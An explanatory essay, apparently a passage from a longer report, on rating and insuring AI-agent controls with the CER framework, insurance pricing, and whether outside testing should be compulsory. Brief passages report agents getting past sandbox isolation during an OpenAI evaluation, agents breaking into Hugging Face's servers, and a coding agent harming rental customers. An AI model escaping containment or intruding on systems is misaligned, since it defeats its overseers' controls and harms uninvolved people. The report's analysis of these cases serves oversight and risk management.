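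An approval gate is partly a technical control and partly an operational one. Software that blocks a payment until a second employee approves it is technical, and CER counts it as evidence of a boundary. The employee's judgement is operational. The effectiveness formula for gates also treats these two parts separately, as enforcement and detection.

The C score is also the lowest of the scores for three ways an agent can go wrong: an authorised user misuses it, the model misbehaves without an attacker, or an outsider manipulates it. An input guard mainly addresses manipulation by outsiders, so even an excellent one can't raise the overall score if nothing limits the other two.

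Suppose the shop's gate does not cover store credit, so the control boundary scores C1. The payment service's list and the record of staff decisions match and go back far enough to score E2. The shop's ordinary business policy doesn't mention AI, so its response is uncertain (R1). CER calls this combination "partially bounded". If the shop extends the gate to store credit and monitors it, C rises to 2 and the result becomes "controlled and retained", meaning the boundary works but the shop still bears the loss. The shop would need cover written for AI losses (R2) to become "transfer-aligned". CER does not score the size of the cover, so even then the policy might pay only part of a large loss.

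CER also treats it as a fault in the control boundary if the shop needs a supplier's records to explain a loss but the contract doesn't require the supplier to keep and produce them. The shop's independent list of refunds is therefore less useful if the payment service may delete it after a month.

CER doesn't fully separate the three questions of a rating. Its C2 requires a deployed and monitored control but does not explicitly require a test that tried to make it fail, so a generous assessor could give C2 to a gate that nobody has attacked. Leung and colleagues have not measured how often assessors agree or compared the scores with a large set of real claims. For now, the most useful part of CER is its ranking, which puts enforced limits first, human judgement second and written rules third.

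### Whether tested controls lower the premium

Leung and colleagues do not name any insurer that uses CER to set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk from agents built on leading models as "largely unpriced". Most of it falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies that insurers wrote without agents in mind. An insurer that has not priced the risk can't offer a discount for a tested gate.

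Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about a system's safeguards, run or require performance tests and simulated attacks, and use the results to set the premium. Insurers normally rely on past insurance claims, but agents and their uses change too quickly for old claims to predict new ones, whereas tests can be run on the version the customer uses today.

The proposal also responds to signs that insurers trust their customers too much. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, almost half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap between their results suggests, but doesn't prove, that this trust is misplaced.

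Several contributors to the report work for insurers and brokers, including Generali, QBE and Aon, but their involvement does not commit their employers to its claims. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. The company would gain if insurers followed the report's recommendation to take account of such standards.

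Some insurers sell cover designed for AI, and others are adding exclusions for it. Testing its controls may not lower an operator's premium, but the operator can ask its insurer what evidence would. It should also ask whether its current policy excludes losses caused by agents. If it does, the operator bears the full cost of any loss its controls don't prevent, even if they are rated C3.

### Should outside tests be compulsory?

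The simplest objection to outside testing is its cost. Suppose an outside test of the shop's four controls costs $15,000 a year. If the test finds that the gate does nothing and the shop repairs it, the expected loss falls from $17,900 to $8,200. That saves $9,700, which is less than the test costs, so the shop would have done better to run its own test of the gate with a few planted refunds.

If 1,000 shops use the same approval software and split the cost of one outside test, each pays $15. Each shop would still have to check its own settings.

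A second difficulty is finding enough competent assessors. Trout and colleagues recommend that standards bodies build accreditation programmes for outside auditors, which suggests that there are too few now. If a law required outside tests before such programmes existed, operators might buy cheap certificates from assessors who only work through a checklist. But predictable demand also gives firms a reason to train assessors. Insurers helped create this kind of expertise in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with electrical hazards.

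Annual tests may also become outdated too quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold between annual tests, and the newer agent may find a way around a control that contained the older one. In OpenAI's case, agents got past the repaired isolation one day after evaluations resumed. A law could instead require a new test after each important change, as LatticeFlow's list does for risk reviews. The operator could run most of these tests automatically, and the outsider could check the method and repeat a random sample of the tests.

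Companies may also prepare for the test and neglect everything outside it. Leung and colleagues expect this problem with their own framework, because once a C2 score lowers a premium, operators have a reason to keep only favorable records and document only the controls that work. The remedies Leung and colleagues see include outside audits, disclosure to regulators and checks by the insurer. An outside auditor helps only by choosing attacks that the operator has not seen and by getting records from a source other than the operator, such as the payment service.

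When testing is voluntary, an operator compares the cost of a test with its own expected loss, but the harm often falls on others, and none of these objections changes that. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation whose agents broke into its servers, and the drivers who arrived for their rental cars had not chosen PocketOS's coding agent. Buyers can't easily reward careful suppliers either, because information about outside testing is often missing. Staufer and colleagues found none for 23 of the 30 agents in their index.

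The case for requiring tested controls is therefore strongest where an agent can do serious or permanent harm to people who did not agree to the risk. It is weak for the shop's refunds, because the shop loses its own money and can test its controls cheaply. If the same agent could also read every customer's address, the main risk would fall on customers, and it would be easier to justify an outside test of what the agent can disclose than one of its refund gate.
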